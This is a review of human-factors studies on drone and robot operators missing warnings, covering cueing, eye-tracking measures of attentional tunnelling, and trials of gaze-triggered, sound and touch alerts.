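Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, describes studies from the late 1990s by Yeh, Wickens and colleagues in which people wearing head-mounted displays searched for military targets. The display cued the expected targets but not a nuclear weapon, which was rarer and more important. The cues helped people find the expected targets but drew their attention away from the weapon. Yeh and Wickens later found that more realistic terrain made people rely more on cues, even when the cues were not fully reliable.

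People could miss the weapon without their attention getting stuck on anything. Someone searching without help checks objects one by one and, on average, finds the target after checking about half of them, so they have roughly an even chance of seeing any other given object on the way. A perfect cue takes them straight to the target, and they may never look at the rest. If people miss the weapon because the cue shortens their search, the remedy would be to make them scan the whole scene before moving on.

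The size of the effect varies across newer experiments. Warden ran three, using a desktop screen, an augmented-reality headset and virtual reality. In each, people tended to make more errors on an unmarked high-priority target when the software marked a routine one. But the difference was not significant even with all three combined, for a total of about 120 participants (p = 0.14). The results are compatible with a range from 1 percentage point fewer errors to 10 points more. High-priority targets appeared on only a few trials, so the experiments could easily have failed to detect a modest effect.

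*Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness (2024)*, a doctoral thesis, reports clearer harm. Informative cues impaired people's search for unmarked targets, and did so again in virtual reality. Irrelevant cues were less harmful in virtual reality than in the preceding experiment, which suggests that extra clutter alone does not explain the harm from informative cues. Warden's results are compatible with an impairment of several percentage points, so they do not contradict this finding.

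Cues can also mislead people about the object they mark. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) asked 56 people wearing augmented-reality headsets to find one object among 48 in a room. For half of them, the cue was wrong on 17 per cent of trials, when the correct response was to report the target missing.

| Type of cue | Accuracy when the cue was right | Accuracy when the cue was wrong |
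|---|---|---|
| Arrow pointing to an object | 89% | 13% |
| Picture of the target | 80% | 43% |

The arrow was the most helpful cue when it was right and among the most harmful when it was wrong. People with the picture had to compare it with real objects, which was slower but gave them more chance to spot a mistake. The low scores partly reflect the difficulty of the task, because wrong cues always led to a lookalike and people without a cue were right only about 65 per cent of the time. Each person also had only two trials in which each type of cue was wrong.

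This experiment tests automation bias and not whether people miss unmarked threats, so it bears mainly on operators who follow a timeline's recommendations unchecked.

More recent work has also found large benefits from cueing. *Enhancing Visual Search in Large Naturalistic Environments with Augmented Reality Cueing* (Warden, Dawkins and Johnson, 2025) found that reliable cues improved search and that two cues together worked better than one, particularly for targets outside the immediate field of view. Removing cues to avoid their side effects would therefore sacrifice these benefits.

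The cueing studies are most relevant to what operators miss on the timeline itself. An operator who has to read the whole schedule to find a conflict may also notice a late arrival, and highlighting the conflict makes that less likely. The same reasoning does not apply to threats on the map, because reading the timeline more thoroughly would not reveal them. Highlighting the conflict could even save time that the operator might spend checking the map.

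## Eye-tracking and heart-rate studies of operators who miss warnings

An eye tracker can often show where people were looking when they missed something, which can't be learned from miss rates such as the 52 and 28 per cent for pilots with and without a flight-path tunnel. A drone operator who never looked at the map while a threat area was on it was looking in the wrong place. If the operator looked straight at the threat and did nothing, there must be another explanation, such as inattentional blindness.

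An eye tracker shows where people look, but not whether they take in what they see. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* uses gaze to judge which information control-room operators are attending to. It relies on the "eye–mind hypothesis", the idea that gaze reflects what a person is thinking about. The hypothesis is often right, but the cases where operators look at information without taking it in matter for safety.

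In *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, Mumaw and Billman describe a simulator study in which researchers put a Boeing 747's autopilot into a mode that would prevent the aircraft from starting its descent. Only four of the 20 pilots made sure in time that the mode was correct. Of the other 16, nine looked at the indicator showing the wrong mode but left the autopilot in that mode. Their eye movements alone would suggest that all nine had checked the autopilot, but they may not have registered what the indicator showed, or may not have known what the mode would do.

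Eye-tracking can also wrongly suggest that an operator missed a warning, because people can notice movement at the edge of their vision without looking at it. Gaze data don't show why someone looked away from a display, either. *Attune* (2026) describes a tool that lets robot operators add their own explanations to a record of their gaze, which could help if people know why their eyes moved.

### How to measure a scan

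The simplest measure is dwell time, the total time a person spends looking at an area of interest, usually given as a percentage. It does not record the order in which the person looks at each area. An operator who watches the timeline for 30 seconds and then the map for 30 seconds has the same dwell times as one who alternates every second, but the first has left the map unwatched for half a minute.

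Two other measures capture some of what dwell time misses. The switching rate is the number of times per minute that the eyes move from one area to another. Gaze transition entropy measures how hard it is to predict which area a person will look at next from the one they are looking at now. Cui, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation*, give the formula:

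H = −Σᵢ pᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ is the share of looks that fall on area i, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that a look at area i is followed by a look at area j. The result, in bits, is zero when the current area always determines the next one, and it rises as the next look becomes less predictable.

Suppose a screen has four areas, including a timeline and a map, and each look lasts one second. The table compares three ways an operator might look around the screen for a minute.

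| Measure | Going round the four areas in a fixed order | Jumping at random among the four areas | Staying on the timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell time on the timeline | 25% | About 25% | 100% |
| Switches per minute | About 60 | About 60 | 0 |
| Gaze transition entropy | 0 bits | 1.58 bits | 0 bits |
| Time between looks at the map | 3 seconds | 3 seconds on average, sometimes much longer | At least the whole minute |

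The random scan has an entropy of log₂ 3, because the next look is equally likely to fall on any of the other three areas. The fixed round and the stare both score zero, although the fixed round is the most thorough scan in the table and the stare is the worst. Low entropy therefore cannot identify tunnelling without another measure, such as dwell time. The measure in the last row, which Mumaw and Billman call "neglect latency", is the most relevant to how long an operator can safely look away from the map.

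Entropy also changes when people simply adjust to what their tasks require. Cui and colleagues reanalysed data from students who used a joystick to keep a moving target inside a square while monitoring gauges and responding to radio messages. When the target became harder to control, and so needed more watching, average entropy fell from 0.23 to 0.19. Entropy was higher among students who received 16 messages in 20 minutes than among those who received four (0.22 compared with 0.19).

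### The robot that turned for base

*Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation* (Dehais, Causse and Tremblay, 2011) provides the clearest demonstration that vehicle operators can miss warnings in plain view. In the experiment, 23 French defence staff used a real unmanned ground vehicle to find and identify a target. They sat in a closed room and could see the vehicle's surroundings only on a single 24-inch screen. The vehicle's panoramic video filled the upper part of the screen. Below it were a map, a message panel and indicators for the battery, control mode and mission stage.

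The mission lasted about four minutes. The robot drove itself to the search area, scanned for the target, then prompted the operator to take over. The target had a short word on each side, and the operator had to steer the robot to within 1.5 metres to read them. While the operator was doing this, an experimenter triggered a low-battery event, and the robot took back control and set off for base.

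Three things on the screen changed:

- The battery icon turned from green to orange, and a "low battery" message appeared beneath it.
- The word "Supervised", meaning that the robot was driving itself, flashed twice.
- The mission stage changed from "Search target" to "Back to base".

Any movement of the joystick overrode the robot until the operator let go. An operator who had missed the warnings could therefore keep steering back towards the target, wondering why the robot kept turning away.

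Eight of the 12 people in the control group persisted with the target. All eight said the robot's behaviour had surprised them, but they had noticed neither the low battery nor the other changes. The other four said they had noticed the failure quickly, and they let the robot go.

This experiment comes closer to Wickens's definition of tunnelling than most missed-event experiments, because the participants knew what they should have been doing. They had practised handling a low battery once and had been told to let the robot return immediately, so carrying on was plainly wrong. A MAUVE operator, by contrast, might sensibly have accepted a few hits from a threat area to reach a target on time. But the evidence that participants missed the warnings comes from their own reports afterwards, and some may have said they had not seen a warning rather than admit they had ignored it.

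The other 11 participants received what the researchers call a cognitive countermeasure. At the moment of the failure, the software removed the video for one second. It then showed in its place an explanation of the robot's behaviour for three seconds, and brought the video back with the explanation on top for three more. The robot stood still throughout.

All 11 noticed the failure, and 10 let the robot return. The eleventh understood the warning but thought there was enough power left and kept trying to identify the target for the remaining 50 seconds. If the countermeasure had no effect, a difference this large in the number who noticed would arise by chance about once in 700 experiments. The share of people who would miss the warnings without it is less certain than its benefit. Eight out of 12 missed them, so the true share could be anywhere from about 35 to 90 per cent.

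### What their eyes and hearts did

The gaze and heart-rate results also differed sharply after the failure. Until then, the two groups had been similar.

| After the battery failure | Control group | Countermeasure group |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking at the video | 91% | 60% |
| Areas looked at, out of nine | 4.7 | 7.8 |
| Change in switching rate from the previous stage | −32% | +328% |
| Heart rate above resting level, beats per minute | 11.5 | 1.6 |

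These figures fit the tunnelling account but do not explain why people missed the warnings. The control averages include the four people who noticed the failure. Dehais and colleagues do not report whether the other eight ever looked at the battery icon, so some may have looked at it without taking it in, like the pilots with the wrong autopilot mode.

The differences may also result partly from the decision to let the robot go. Someone who has handed over control no longer needs to study the video and can look around, while someone still trying to read a word on a target needs the video constantly. The decision may also partly explain the difference in heart rate. Dehais and colleagues suggest that the lower rate reflects less stress, which is plausible, but most of the control group were also still steering and struggling with a robot that did not follow their commands. The researchers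 consider heart rate a poor basis for detecting tunnelling as it happens, because it varies a lot from person to person, changes with emotion, and is hard to interpret over short periods.

### Letting go before looking elsewhere

Operators who are concentrating on something else can miss the alarm meant to break their concentration. In a theory by the psychologists Michael Posner and Stanislas Dehaene, turning to something new takes three steps: disengaging attention from the current object, shifting it, and engaging it on the new one. A brighter icon or louder alarm helps with the last two steps. Dehais and colleagues argue that operators in a conflict with automation get stuck on the first, so adding information does little until they disengage from what they are already watching. The countermeasure of removing the video follows from this theory, because it disengages their attention for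 them.

The first second provides the best evidence for this idea, because the explanation had not yet appeared. Nine of the 11 participants looked at another area within that second. Five looked at the battery gauge, three at the mission stage and one at the map. The blank screen seems to have been enough to direct most participants to useful information. But they may have reasoned that a blank video meant a fault and looked for it, which would not require a special mechanism for releasing attention.

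The experiment does not isolate the effect of removing the video on the final result, because everyone who lost the video also received an explanation where they were already looking. The robot standing still may also have helped. A third group that saw the explanation over an uninterrupted video would have separated these effects. If that group had done equally well, designers could put important messages where operators are looking without removing the video.

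The difference matters because removing information can be dangerous. Dehais and colleagues recommend doing so only as a last resort, when ordinary alerts have failed and safety is at risk, and only if the software can reliably judge the situation. They stopped the robot while its operator could not see.

The operator needed this live video from moment to moment to steer, so removing it would be less safe than removing a timeline. For the same reason, the high miss rate may not apply to timelines.

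Removal would also do little for an operator who knows about the threat but prefers to finish the schedule, as the eleventh participant did. In an earlier flight-simulator experiment by Dehais and other colleagues, two of the 13 pilots who received a countermeasure likewise continued to land although they knew it was dangerous.

### Could software detect tunnelling?

Software would have to recognise tunnelling as it happens to use a countermeasure only when needed. In *Ocular metrics for detecting attentional tunnelling*, Regis, Dehais and colleagues (2012) looked for signs of tunnelling in the eye movements from the robot experiment. They wanted measures that would work on any screen, because dwell time and switching rate require someone to define the areas of each new display.

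One algorithm labels every reading from the eye tracker as a blink, a saccade (a rapid jump of the eyes) or one of three kinds of fixation, in which the eyes stay roughly still. Fixations shorter than 240 milliseconds are assumed to be too brief for more than a quick search, while those longer than 320 milliseconds indicate that the person is extracting information. The algorithm treats anything in between as undetermined. It also calculates how fast the eyes are moving.

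After the battery failure, the control group's eyes moved more slowly on average. The two groups differed significantly in their shares of short and undetermined fixations, but not in the share of saccades (p = 0.16) or the ratio of fixations to saccades (p = 0.09). Oddly, the "undetermined" category was informative, although the researchers had included it only as a buffer. They suspect that the thresholds are wrong. The eye tracker also took only one reading every 40 milliseconds, so a single reading could change a fixation's category.

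A more serious problem is that Regis and colleagues compared the control group with the countermeasure group, rather than people who missed the warnings with people who noticed them. Their measures may therefore have detected the effects of the countermeasure. Comparing the eight control participants who persisted with the four who did not would have been a fairer test, although with so few people it could have detected only a very large difference.

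A detector has to identify tunnelling in one person at one moment, so even a reliable difference between group averages is not enough to build one. It can miss an episode of tunnelling, or raise a false alarm by reporting tunnelling when the operator is dividing attention well for the situation.

In both groups of the robot experiment, the time spent on the video rose and the switching rate fell through the first three stages of the mission, before anything had gone wrong. A detector that responded to a narrow gaze would probably have sounded for many of these operators, even though they were concentrating on the target as their job required.

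False alarms would also tend to outnumber correct ones, because tunnelling is presumably uncommon. Suppose an operator tunnels during one minute in every 60, and a detector catches 90 per cent of those minutes but also sounds during 5 per cent of normal ones. Over 60 hours, it would catch 54 minutes of tunnelling and raise 177 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in four would be right. If each alarm blanked the timeline, the software would interrupt good work about three times an hour, and operators would soon want to switch it off.

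### What counts as tunnelling in the training data

Any detector depends on how its designers decide which moments count as tunnelling. Some use gaze alone. *Investigating the role of flight phase and task difficulty* counts a "cognitive tunneling" bout whenever a pilot looks only outside the cockpit for at least 10 seconds. This rule is easy to apply, but a pilot about to touch down may have good reason to look outside that long. *The Attention-Aware Pipeline* (2026) identifies tunnelling in a bass player during a band rehearsal, partly because the player spent 66 per cent of the looking time on the band's leader, although following the leader is a large part of a bass player's job. The player also blinked more than twice as often as a resting person, which the researchers took as a sign of stress.

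*Spatial–Temporal EEG Imaging for Dual-Loop Neuro-Adaptive Simulation* describes software that learns to recognise "channelized attention" from brain signals recorded at the scalp. Its training examples are periods when pilots looked at the centre of the simulator and performed their main task normally, with no secondary task to neglect. The software could therefore learn to recognise these periods perfectly and still be unable to distinguish tunnelling from ordinary concentration.

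Grivel and colleagues used a stricter definition, counting an episode of tunnelling only when a person missed a visual alarm and also ignored all secondary tasks for more than 20 seconds. They found 15 episodes among the 15 people with usable data, and about half of the participants were affected. To encourage tunnelling, they had turned the main task into a game with points and a 15-second countdown, so some participants may have decided that the game mattered more than the alarms.

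In most cases, the side-to-side movement of the eyes became more irregular during these episodes. This is compatible with attention fixed on one area, because Grivel and colleagues measured the exact position of the gaze, not the area it fell on. Someone following a cursor around one small window can have very irregular eye movements without looking outside it. Whether the movements become more or less irregular therefore probably depends on what is absorbing the person, and a detector tuned on a tracking game might not work for someone reading a timeline. The researchers report how clearly the two states differed statistically, but not how many episodes a detector would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

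A different approach is to look for gaze patterns that go with good performance, without labelling any of them as tunnelling. Jei, Armstrong and Sasangohar (2026), in *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* (a military abbreviation for command, communications and surveillance systems), analysed the gaze of 35 cadets and student veterans in a simulated command centre. Each participant protected a convoy in two missions, using a large display with a map above a timeline. The researchers divided the display into 21 areas and measured how often participants' eyes returned to the same areas in the same order.

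People whose repeated sequences lasted longer tended to score worse, while those with a greater variety of sequences scored better. A moderate amount of repetition went with the best scores. This suggests that operators do best with a routine they are willing to break.

The main analysis counts each person's two missions separately and selects its measures from a long list, which makes chance findings more likely. The measures also overlap so heavily that their separate effects are hard to trust. The advantage of moderately regular sequences disappeared in the second mission. The selection procedure dropped a measure of how long people dwell in one area, which the researchers associate with tunnelling. The single eye tracker covered only the main display. Because the analysis treats all 21 areas alike, it cannot show whether the poorer commanders were stuck on the timeline, the map or something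 else.

Software can avoid some of these problems if it tracks mission events as well as the operator's gaze. The same command centre, like the one in *Eyes on the Mission*, used gaze to trigger cues only when a commander had overlooked a particular event or failed to act on it.

### Asking operators where a drone is

In *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness* (Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte, 2025), five military helicopter pilots used a map and a timeline to supervise up to seven simulated drones. When a message on a side screen told a pilot to look at a particular drone, the researchers timed how long the pilot's eyes took to reach it after leaving the message.

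The idea is that a pilot who knows where the drone is will look straight at it, while one who has lost track will have to search.

| Number of drones | Responses timed | Median time (seconds) | Standard deviation (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 16 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 14 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Shillig and colleagues conclude that pilots can keep track of far fewer than the five to seven drones they had expected, because responses became slower between two drones and three. The data do not really support this, since none of the differences was significant and pilots with four drones were almost as fast as pilots with two. They also say that responses became more variable as drones were added, but the spread with two drones was nearly as large as with six or seven. They attribute the slowest responses with two drones to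 inadequate training. Since the number of drones rose during the session, practice could also have hidden a real decline in performance.

The timing may make the pilots look more aware than they were. It started only when a pilot's eyes left the message, so a pilot who paused to remember where a drone was before looking away would appear to have known immediately.

Even so, with seven drones on the map, the typical pilot took only about two-thirds of a second to find the right one. If this is at all typical of drone supervision, forgetting where a drone is cannot explain why a MAUVE operator left one circling for nearly five minutes. That operator could probably have found the drone almost at once but had no prompt to look for it.

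The pilots' mistakes are more informative than their average times. When they were unsure, they often looked first at the wrong drone, which tended to be one they had dealt with recently. An operator who has spent several minutes rearranging drone 4's schedule may likewise keep returning to drone 4 when another drone needs help.

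## Trials of alerts that bring attention back

Operators are most likely to miss an alert about the map when they are absorbed in something else, which is also when the alert is most useful. Most of the robot operators without a countermeasure missed warnings on the screen in front of them. An alarm sound did not significantly help Wickens and Dixon's pilots while they were inspecting a target. Blanking the screen is too drastic to use for every new threat area.

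Less drastic alerts differ in where they appear, which sense they use and when they come on.

| Alert | How it might reach an absorbed operator | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Message beside the timeline | The operator is already looking nearby | The operator reads it but never turns to the map |
| Mark on the map | It shows what has happened and where | The operator has to look at the map first |
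| Sound | It works wherever the eyes are | Other sounds mask it, or the operator tunes it out |
| Touch | It works in a noisy room | The equipment fits badly, or all the signals feel alike |
| Any of these, but only after gaze shows a miss | It spares operators who have already looked | The operator looked without noticing, or the eye tracker fails |

### Cues that follow a missed look

*Eyes on the Mission*, published in January 2026 by Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, describes the fullest test of gaze-triggered cues in a setting with both a map and a timeline. Twenty-five students, most of them in officer training or a cadet corps, each commanded a simulated mission to protect a convoy. Simulated colleagues flew drones ahead of the convoy to find enemy missiles, and a strike team destroyed the ones they found. The commander could stop the convoy, change its route, move a drone to another region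 or request extra surveillance.

The main wall display had a map with a timeline beneath it. The timeline showed planned strikes, known and potential threats, and drone losses. Two more wall displays and a touchscreen table showed other information and controls.

An eye tracker in front of the main display recorded where the commander was looking. The software showed a cue only if a critical change occurred, such as the loss of a drone, and the commander did not look at the relevant area within three seconds. The cue could be a message in the strip between the map and the timeline, a communication indicator turning red, or a red box blinking on the timeline around a strike that would come after the convoy was already in range.

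The map never flashed or changed colour. The researchers put the messages just above the timeline because it was one of the areas people looked at most, and because a short eye movement takes little effort. An operator looking at the timeline can learn there about events on the map, but may still have to look up at the map for details. One participant described seeing that a drone had been destroyed, checking the map to find out which one, and leaving it alone if the area was not critical.

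The same placement does not help a commander who is facing another wall display or the table. The researchers acknowledge that the cues covered only a small part of the commander's surroundings.

### Did the cues improve performance?

Each participant completed one mission with cues and one without, and about half had the cues first. Participants could score up to 100 points: 50 for the convoy's remaining health, 35 for speed and 15 for reporting late strikes. Scores were higher with cues (p = 0.013).

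The order of the missions mattered, however. People who started without cues did much better on their second mission, which had cues (p < 0.001), while people who started with cues scored about the same on both missions (p = 0.770). The researchers suggest that the cues helped most once people had some experience of the task.

Ordinary practice could produce the same pattern. Suppose the cues add 10 points and having already done one mission adds another 10. People who get the cues second score 20 points higher in their second mission than in their first, because they then have both the cues and the practice. People who get the cues first have the cues in one mission and the practice in the other, so their scores stay level. The result does not show that cues fail to help beginners. With only two missions per person, the experiment cannot distinguish the effect of practice from that of cues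 that help only experienced people, and the researchers recommend a test with separate groups.

It is also hard to say what the cues improved, because the analysis covers only the combined score. Reporting late strikes earned points, and the blinking box pointed directly at late strikes. Some of the gain could have come from those reports, without commanders keeping a better watch on anything else.

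The researchers also called each commander away twice per mission to do another task, then timed the first decision after the commander's return. For complex decisions, the median time was 7 seconds with cues and 11 without. For simple decisions, it was 5 seconds with cues and 4 without. Neither difference was significant.

### Where the commanders looked

The published gaze comparison covers four areas of the main display but leaves out the map, so it does not show whether the cues brought people back to the map.

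| Area | Median looking time without cues | Median looking time with cues | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map | Not reported | Not reported | – |
| Timeline | 97.6 s | 81.5 s | 0.747 |
| Convoy health bar | 19.0 s | 13.2 s | 0.046 |
| Messages | 6.1 s | 4.7 s | 0.073 |
| Communication status | 4.1 s | 3.4 s | 0.812 |

The cues did not detectably change the total time commanders spent looking at the timeline, or the number or average length of their looks. There may have been little timeline tunnelling to reduce, since even without cues a typical commander spent only about 6 to 8 per cent of a mission looking at the timeline. That estimate is based on the two missions together taking 40 to 50 minutes.

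The clearest change was that people spent less time watching the convoy health bar when they had cues. Their individual looks at it were also shorter (p = 0.012). But the researchers made 16 comparisons of this kind, and about one of them would reach significance by chance.

The paper's abstract also states that longer and more frequent looks at critical areas were negatively correlated with performance, but the results section reports only comparisons between missions with and without cues, not this correlation. Even a strong correlation would not show which caused the other. The researchers suggest that poor performance could cause the long looks. The health bar falls when the enemy hits the convoy or when the commander holds it in place too long, and commanders have good reason to watch a falling bar. Confusion about the mission might also make a commander both stare longer and decide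 worse, in which case training that person to look away sooner would not help.

### The cues that 88 per cent did not notice

The researchers report that 88 per cent of participants, which would be 22 of the 25, did not notice the cues. They take this as a sign that the cues were unobtrusive, and suggest that people may have used the information unconsciously.

A simpler explanation is that people saw the messages but did not realise anything had been added. The interviewers asked whether participants had noticed a difference between the two missions. Someone could read that a drone was gone, send another and forget the message, then truthfully answer no. Participants also looked at the message strip in the missions without cues, so it was not new to them.

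The researchers do not report how many cues appeared, or how often a commander looked at one and then acted. If most people did not see the cues, the cues are less likely to have caused the higher scores. The trial would also be weak evidence about whether the cues annoy people, because people are unlikely to complain about something they have not noticed.

### Adding sound

The study of gaze sequences by Jei and colleagues, published in June 2026, followed up the January study in the same simulator with 35 new participants. Everyone had gaze-triggered cues in both missions. The cues were visual only in one mission, and came with a short beep and a spoken message in the other. The experiment can therefore show what sound adds to visual cues, but not whether either kind is better than none.

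Scores were about 8.8 points higher with sound (p = 0.049), with an uncertainty range from almost no benefit to about 18 points. This estimate comes from the same statistical model as the gaze findings and has the same weaknesses.

This time the researchers examined what happened around each major event. With sound, commanders noticed 64 per cent of events before any cue appeared, compared with 46 per cent when the cues were visual only (p = 0.003). This is surprising because the sound played only after a commander had missed something or failed to act. Jei and colleagues suggest that the beeps made people more alert, although they did not measure alertness. The sounds may also have drawn people back to the main display, where they could more easily see the next event, or taught them to check it more often to avoid another beep.

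Commanders who had sound as well as visual cues missed fewer events, but they did not act faster. The software gave a cue when a commander had either missed an event or seen it and not responded, and the number of cues was almost the same with and without sound (p = 0.94). More of the cues with sound must therefore have followed events the commander had already seen. After a cue, commanders with sound were slightly less likely to look at the event than those with visual cues alone, but the difference was not significant. The spoken message may have told them enough that they didn't need to look.

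Jei and colleagues conclude that the next version should also recommend what to do. That might help, but MAUVE's timeline, which recommended actions, suggests that recommendations can create extra work for operators.

### How recurrence analysis describes a scan

The June study's findings about repeated gaze sequences come from recurrence quantification analysis, which measures how a sequence repeats itself. The researchers numbered the areas of the display and recorded the order in which each commander looked at them. They then compared every moment in the mission with every other moment.

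To picture this, write the sequence along the top and down the side of a square grid, and put a dot wherever the row and the column show the same area. A commander who looks at the map, timeline and messages in turn, then repeats the round, produces diagonal lines of dots. A commander who stays in one area produces a solid block. The analysis summarises the grid in a few numbers:

- The recurrence rate is the share of the grid that dots fill, which shows how often the eyes return to the same areas.
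- Determinism is the share of dots that lie on diagonal lines, which shows how much of the returning follows a set order.
- Average diagonal length shows how long a repeated sequence lasts.
- Entropy, in this analysis, is the variety of diagonal lengths.

The longer sequences that went with lower scores appear here as long diagonals, which Jei and colleagues associate with tunnelling. A solid block also contains diagonals. In a sequence of six looks, going round three areas twice gives one diagonal of three dots, while looking only at the timeline gives diagonals of five, four, three and two dots, an average of 3.5. Both counts leave out single dots and the main diagonal, where each moment matches itself. A long average diagonal, like low gaze transition entropy, can therefore come from either a thorough round or a fixed stare.

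### Sound and touch in the drone simulator

Earlier experiments in MAUVE tested alerts that did not depend on gaze. *Assessing the Impact of Haptic Peripheral Displays for UAV Operators* (Donmez, Graham and Cummings, 2008) reports a pilot study of touch alerts and includes as an appendix a 2007 experiment on sound alerts by Graham and Cummings. In both, simulated winds either pushed drones off course, which showed on the map, or slowed them so that they would be late, which showed on the timeline. In this research, the course deviations come closest to testing whether an alert speeds up responses to the map.

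Graham and Cummings analysed data from 39 military personnel. Some heard a single beep when a drone left its path, while others heard a continuous sound whose rhythm changed as the drone drifted. The group that heard the continuous sound responded faster (p = 0.01).

The continuous sound could slow responses to the other display. People who heard it for course deviations but a single beep for late arrivals were the slowest to deal with late arrivals, particularly when supervising four drones. The researchers suspect that the continuous sound masked the beep, which lasted only about 18 milliseconds. A longer beep might have been heard. The problem disappeared when both sounds were continuous, because the late-arrival sound went on until the operator dealt with it. No one failed to respond to a late arrival.

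The touch study delivered the same alerts through a wristband that vibrated for course deviations and a vest with air bladders that inflated for late arrivals. Donmez and colleagues analysed data from 12 people, each of whom tried two versions of the alerts. In the continuous version, the wristband buzzed throughout, more strongly and more often as a drone drifted off course, and the vest stayed inflated until the operator acted. In the threshold version, the wristband buzzed once when a drone was 10 degrees off course, and the vest inflated for two seconds.

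| | Faster version | Difference in response time | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course deviations | Continuous | 2.5 s | 0.0005 |
| Late arrivals | Threshold | 1.7 s | 0.02 |

Donmez and colleagues conclude that continuous signals suit gradual changes and brief ones suit discrete events. The result for course deviations is fairly convincing, although the continuous wristband started buzzing well before the deviation reached 10 degrees, so it may have done better partly because it warned operators earlier.

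The threshold version's advantage for late arrivals disappears if the analysis includes five very slow responses, of 34 to 42 seconds, that the researchers removed. Four of the five were in the threshold version. The researchers had reasons to remove them, since one person could hardly feel the vest and on at least one occasion it apparently did not inflate. But the risk of a threshold alert is that a person can miss a brief signal entirely, so an average that excludes the misses makes the threshold version look better than it is.

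Neither experiment had a condition without sound or touch alerts. People missed very few events in either, but the displays also showed every problem visually, and a late arrival now turned its marker red. The experiments therefore show which alerts worked faster than others, but not how much any of them improved on the screens alone.

### Notices on the map

An operator alerted to a problem by a sound still has to find it. In *Guided Attention For Autonomous System Supervision*, Cook, Smallman and colleagues (2012) tested four ways of presenting notices to people monitoring several drone missions at once. Participants had to decide which events needed their intervention and which the route-planning software could handle alone.

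The notices appeared in a separate panel or on the map, where they were unsorted, sorted by priority, or sorted in a way that people could adjust to their task. People were faster and more accurate with the two sorted versions than with the separate panel or the unsorted map. Sorting may have helped because people didn't have to work out how important each notice was.

People monitored faster with the adjustable version than with the fixed one, but they took significant time to set it up correctly, which reduced the advantage. An operator absorbed in a schedule is unlikely to stop and adjust the alert settings, so the fixed version may be safer for busy periods.

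Cook and colleagues asked people to sort through the notices as their main task, so the experiment is a good test of how to present notices but a poor test of whether a notice on the map can interrupt someone looking at another screen.

Alerts that get people to look sooner may also not speed up their work. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Mechanisms in Drone Delivery Interaction Interfaces*, compared instructions that popped up when needed with instructions that stayed on display. The 32 students whose data they kept tended to look at key information sooner with the pop-ups, but they finished their tasks no faster. The researchers did not report a significance test for the difference in how soon the students looked.

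### Timelines that help people catch up

A timeline can also direct people to the map if it records what has happened there. In *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Scott, Mercier and colleagues (2006) added a third screen to a four-drone simulator to help operators who had been called away. Its timeline ran backwards from the present and used icons to mark past events, such as a threat area appearing or vanishing. Selecting an icon showed the map as it was at that moment. In another version, operators could also replay a period at about ten times normal speed.

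One situation in the experiment shows why history can matter. An operator returns to find a threat area across a drone's route and could steer around either side. The northern side is better because the threat has been moving south while the operator was away, but the current map does not show that movement.

Nine students took part, each leaving the simulator six times for about two minutes. Those with the event timeline detected 90 per cent of the events they had missed, compared with 75 per cent for those without it. With so few participants, this difference is only a trend. The researchers also describe decisions in simple situations as significantly more accurate with the timeline, but the p-value was 0.102, just above their lenient threshold of 0.1.

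Participants found the timeline cluttered. They relied on the icons for threats and targets, and used the icons for changes in drone status mainly to complete the experimenters' reports. In simple situations, reading the timeline tended to slow them down, because the current map already showed what to do.

A later version moved to the command-centre simulator that the 2026 studies used. *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Mission Control Operations* (Wan, Scott and Cummings, 2007) gives the full results for 12 people, and *Mitigating Supervisory-level Interruptions in Mission Control Operations* (Scott, Wan and colleagues, 2008) summarises the same experiment. After an interruption that called for a complex decision, three of the six people with the timeline chose the best action, compared with one of the six without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Overall scores did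 not differ.

In the full report, military participants took longer to resume work with the timeline only when decisions were complex, averaging 36 seconds with it and 11 without. For simple decisions, they were about 9 seconds faster with it. The shorter paper reports the 25-second delay, which would be serious if it applied to all decisions, without limiting it to complex ones. These averages come from only five or six people.

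According to the computer logs, only two participants ever selected anything on the timeline. It was on a tablet in front of the commander, and people found it distracting to look back and forth between the tablet and the wall. The researchers recommended moving the timeline to the wall displays. By 2026 the recovery timeline was directly under the map, and *Eyes on the Mission* found that it was among the areas commanders looked at most.

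*Supervisory-level interruption recovery in time-critical control tasks* (Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings, 2014) reports the strongest result in favour of these aids. An interactive timeline of past events helped commanders of a simulated drone mission recover from interruptions faster and more accurately.

Hodgetts (2015) tested two aids in a simulated defence task. One gave an overview of events in time, and the other listed recent changes in a table. Earlier work had found that both improved situation awareness, but in this experiment people with either aid took longer to resume work after an interruption, continued to make decisions more slowly and defended less effectively than people with no aid.

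The findings may conflict because only some aids save more time than they take to read. A list of changes is another display, and an operator can spend too long looking at it, as with any other. The aids most likely to help are probably short, close to the map and limited to events that require action. A row for threats on MAUVE's timeline would at least show them to an operator who looked only at the timeline.

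### What alerts cost

The three-second rule in the command centre would produce many unnecessary alerts, each of which would interrupt useful work. For the operator in the earlier example, whose best interval between looks at the map is 42 seconds, only about 7 per cent of new events would fall in the last three seconds before a look. The other 93 per cent would trigger a cue, even though the operator was dividing attention as well as possible. A three-second cue therefore works more like an ordinary alarm with a short delay than a detector of tunnelling. A longer delay would reduce the interruptions, but a drone heading for a threat might not have the extra time.

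The June version gives a cue when a commander sees an event and does not act, so it can also interrupt people who have made a good decision not to act. It would have cued the January participant who left a lost drone alone in an unimportant area.

Gaze-triggered cues can also fail to appear when an operator needs them. The software treats looking at an area as knowing what is there, so it may withhold the cue from someone who looked straight at a change without noticing it. Adding sound or brighter colours to the cue does not help that person, because the cue never appears.

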